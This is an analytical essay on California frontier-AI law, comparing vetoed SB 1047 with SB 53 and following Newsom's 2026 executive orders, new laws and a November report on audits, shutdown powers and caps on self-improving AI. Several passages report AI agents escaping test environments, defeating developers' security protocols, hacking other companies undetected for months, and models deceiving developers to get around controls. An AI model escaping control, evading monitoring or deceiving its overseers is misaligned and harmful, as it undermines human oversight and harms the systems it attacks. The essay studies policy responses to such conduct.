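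Incident reporting depends more on actual harm. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not require a report, whereas SB 1047 would have required one if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition so that reports would not overwhelm agencies, but a state trying to act before a catastrophe would want early warnings such as the theft of a model.

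SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

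The table compares the main duties in the two texts.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care, published with redactions | Published framework with no minimum standard, which the developer must follow |
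| Limits on release | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Shutdown requirement | Yes, for training and all copies under the developer's control | None |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None; the framework describes the use of outside evaluators |
| Liability | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, for violations causing harm or an imminent threat; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
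| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

For a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### What became of the objections in the veto message

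*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not repeat the line about catastrophe. Newsom comes closest when he credits the experts with a roadmap for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively". He still argues that California should act in the absence of federal rules, and he praises a provision that lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. He does not mention SB 1047, small models, high-risk settings or a false sense of security.

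Newsom would have had trouble repeating those objections, because SB 53 uses the same training-compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. A small, specialized model therefore remains outside the law however dangerous it is. The main duties apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential and risky models. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Cohen had suggested roughly this approach in 2024.

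SB 53 also does not address Newsom's objection about how AI is used. It regulates the companies that develop models, not the businesses that deploy them (MultiState, 2025).

Newsom could defend the change by pointing to SB 53's lighter duties. A crude threshold does less damage when it determines who must publish a document than when it determines who may release a product. That reasonably answers the worry about innovation, but it doesn't answer his lead objection, the false sense of security. Either compute thresholds were not a decisive problem for him in 2024 or he changed his mind within a year, and he gives no sign in the signing message that he did.

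SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047, which left the compute thresholds to a state agency. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The department may recommend replacing compute with another measure, as Bommasani and colleagues had urged, but the law cannot keep pace with the technology in the way Newsom had asked.

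### What the year cost and what it bought

SB 1047's first duties would have begun on January 1, 2025, and SB 53's began on January 1, 2026, so the delay was one year. SB 1047's percentage penalties would not yet have applied in 2025, but the attorney general could already have sought damages and court orders. The leading companies were already testing their models and publishing some of the results voluntarily, as the report's examples show. But in 2025 California had no way to compel the others to do the same or to hold the leaders to their promises. SB 53 never introduced SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases, so the loss of those provisions was not limited to one year.

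In return, the state got a law that more people would accept, including the governor. The LessWrong commenter who had feared there might not be another try was wrong. Anthropic, which had called SB 1047 imperfect, supported SB 53. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for convening the experts and "working with us to refine the legislation". It also quotes Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who said more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both bills, celebrated in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature had passed a similar measure, the RAISE Act.

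The votes changed less. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favor of SB 53, compared with 48 for SB 1047. In the Senate, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final vote as 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047. Several industry groups still opposed the bill or wanted further changes when the Assembly committee last reviewed it on September 11, though the committee cautioned that some of their positions might not reflect the latest amendments.

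Much of the added support probably came from weakening the bill. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press), Winshell (2025) judged that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The committee's analysis supports this. It lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing contractors from whistleblower protection.

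By September, lawmakers had also dropped outside audits. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added yearly audits to carry out the experts' advice on third-party assessment, and had delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. The experts had called independent verification necessary, so the opposition explains their removal better than the evidence does.

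## What Newsom did in 2026 after incidents with AI agents

Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom asked state agencies how to require outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, both of which were in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. During those months, the public learned that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision) had broken into other companies' systems. Newsom cited those break-ins as a reason to act. They make 2026 the best test so far of his statement that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe.

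### The March order on state purchases

Newsom's order of March 30, N-5-26, concerns the AI products that the state government buys and had little to do with catastrophes. He later said it aimed to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. According to the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, the order directs two state departments to develop certifications for companies seeking state contracts. The companies would have to attest to their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". The order also lets the state's chief information security officer bypass a federal decision to label a supplier a security risk if the officer finds the decision improper.

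R Street, which had approved of the veto message, accused Newsom of now adopting "the exact framework he decried in 2024". It objected that the order defines none of its key terms, sets no threshold for compliance and gives rejected companies no appeal. It also said the order would hold a tool for summarizing meeting notes to the same standards as one for predictive policing. Its article misdates the veto to September 9.

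The last point is fair if the departments write a single certification for every product, because Newsom complained in 2024 about strict standards for "even the most basic functions". But the order only sets terms for selling to the state. A company that refuses them loses government contracts, which is less than R Street's "losing access to the world's fourth-largest economy". The charge that Newsom abandoned his demand for evidence is weaker, because in 2025 his own experts listed bias and privacy violations among the AI risks with established evidence of harm. R Street does show that the order lacks definitions, but that is a drafting problem with little bearing on what Newsom said about catastrophes.

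### Whether the incidents amounted to a catastrophe

Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, published by the nonprofit news site CalMatters, that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated September 18, Newsom wrote that agents had worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat the developers' security protocols, and that some of the hacking went undetected for months. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

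Newsom's office named one incident, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, mentions a cyberattack involving hundreds of agents, which is probably the same incident.

Neither Newsom nor his office has attributed any deaths or a dollar amount of damage to the Hugging Face attack. From what the state has published, the attack fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047 and of the deaths, injuries or damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

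It was a serious warning, though, and the two laws treat warnings differently. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule would probably have covered an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company, because such an incident shows that the developer's controls can fail and that the model can carry out an attack nobody ordered.

The developer could argue that it had nothing to report under SB 53. Before harm occurs, the law covers only deception outside a test, and these agents started inside a test. Newsom evidently saw the problem, because he asked for a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover the ones developers had just disclosed.

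SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. The developers already had security protocols, and the agents defeated them. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little good until a company notices the break-in. The bill's most likely benefit would have been that the attorney general learned sooner about incidents the companies did notice.

Another dispute in 2024 was over whether the harms covered by Wiener's bill were hypothetical, as some opponents said. Wiener said people were already trying to commit them. The bioweapon attempts in Newsom's order support Wiener's claim, although the order does not disclose how close anyone came or how much the AI products helped.

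### The September laws and order

About a week before the order, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

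*Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented SB 813 as California's answer to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess the dangers. When Newsom signed the bill, McNerney's office added that it enacted one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel.

That is only partly true. The experts of 2025 had treated verification as essential, and California had in effect begun licensing verifiers. But as Kuang pointed out, neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to outside monitoring anyway, but developers that make no such promise can go without it.

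Newsom addressed this gap in N-9-26. He gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 to complete the groundwork for the auditors' registry. He also told the agency to consult national experts and report by November 16, 2026 on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

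- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

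The order binds state agencies and imposes no requirements on developers. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), goes further by mentioning a proposal for outsiders to "write safety plans" for AI companies. The order addresses only verifying the companies' own documents.

In the release, Newsom promised to work "thoughtfully but with urgent velocity", much as he had promised on the day of the veto to work "thoughtfully — and swiftly". His first expert group had taken more than eight months to publish its report, but this time the agency had less than two months. In the order, he recounted his record on AI since 2023, including the 2025 report and SB 53, but left out SB 1047.

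The politics had also changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development and for outside monitoring, and several other industry leaders had endorsed this. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy", so federal rules looked unlikely. Newsom, who may run for president in 2028, had less reason to fear industry resistance than in 2024 and could contrast himself with Trump.

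### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

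*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the proposals. The table compares them with the vetoed bill and current law.

| Proposal of November 2026 | Closest provision in SB 1047 | Law as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Developers write their own protocols but must take reasonable care; the state issues guidance | Large developers write and follow their own frameworks, with no minimum standard |
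| Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Yearly outside audits from 2026 | No duty to use an outside evaluator |
| Wider reporting of safety incidents | Reports within 72 hours, including some incidents that have harmed nobody | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, mostly of actual harm |
| Verified shutdown protocols, and state power to order an immediate shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | None |
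| State power to cap AI that designs its own successors | None | None |

Three of the proposals revive duties from SB 1047 and extend them. Outsiders would test models throughout their development, rather than audit the company once a year as SB 1047 would have required. The report would also let the state order a shutdown itself in an emergency, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to go to court.

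State standards are a larger departure, because both of Wiener's bills let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, while under the new proposal the state would decide what counts as safe enough. To do that, the state needs to know what a good standard is, but the experts of 2025 had judged the science of testing AI immature. Standards written quickly could require tests that reveal little.

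The proposed cap deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. SB 1047 had no such provision. Newsom's office argues that unchecked self-improvement could leave people unable to see or control how AI develops. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI described the proposal as "banning" the practice. The governor's summary uses more cautious wording, describing a power to cap it, so the state could set a limit without forbidding the practice. Such a cap would restrict how a company does research before it has a product to release, which is a much deeper intervention than anything Newsom vetoed.

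The governor's collection of comments contains only praise, but some of it is informative. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed a recommendation that heavy spending on AI research should qualify a company as a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, whose main duties don't cover a well-funded startup with few sales. It would also bring back spending as a trigger for regulation, although Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for relying on cost. Bullock noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. Those choices matter because a verifier that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

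### What is law and what is still a proposal

The November report contains only recommendations. The laws in place are SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, and none of them allows the state to shut down a model or requires developers to give evaluators access.

In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session, and AVERI urged him to call one or use his existing powers. By early December he had not called one. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 1 that Newsom planned another executive order for the following week, which would let agencies start administrative work on AI bills before the legislature passes them.

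Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, without naming them. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development. Newsom would prefer the legislature to pass the bills in a special session so they could take effect immediately. But a new legislature is due to be sworn in on December 7, and Wolffe thought Newsom's successor was more likely to make that decision.

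Newsom's successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who takes office in January 2027. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September, during the campaign, that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements Newsom wanted.

In November Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said he intended to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Public trust, he said, had to rest on verification, "not pinky promises". His list includes most of the report's proposals but not the cap on self-improving AI. He also promised to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which leaves him free to drop proposals or add to them.

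### The 2024 line after the incidents

Kuang called the September order a "change of tune" on measures Newsom had vetoed. Newsom's actions changed more than his stated views. In the veto message, he had objected to which models the bill covered, its disregard for how people use AI, and its lack of an empirical basis, but not to audits or a shutdown requirement.

The November proposals meet the first objection if the baseline standards apply to all AI companies. They do not meet the second, because the governor's summary ties none of the duties to high-risk uses.

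Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of Kuang's story, again quotes the line about catastrophe and keeps the words "I agree with the author". Kuang gives the threat to innovation as Newsom's reason for the veto, and leaves out both the "false sense of security" and the demand for a trajectory analysis. These omissions make the line read as a promise that Newsom took two years to act on. But Newsom had also demanded evidence, so the line was a promise to act once the state had the right kind, and a defender could say that the incidents supplied it.

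The June 2025 report by Newsom's experts weakens that defense. It already gave him a good deal of evidence about capabilities, which SB 53 suggests was enough to act on. Yet he then signed a law without audits or a shutdown requirement, and asked for both only after agents had attacked real companies. The evidence may have persuaded him, but public alarm and the industry's new position also made tougher rules much easier to propose.

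Newsom now describes his policy in terms close to his 2024 line. In November he said that California "isn't waiting until it is too late". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that when asked in December whether he was trying to influence Becerra's administration, he replied that he wanted the state to "get ahead of things". Wiener had argued for SB 1047 in almost the same words.

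Newsom acted before a catastrophe as both SB 1047 and SB 53 define it, but he acted on the measures he had rejected in 2024 only after a warning. That approach depends on the first warning being mild. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the dilemma that rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to reduce the danger if AI abilities leap ahead. The Hugging Face attack left California time to respond, but even if the legislature acts early in 2027, the state will get a shutdown requirement about two years later than under SB 1047.
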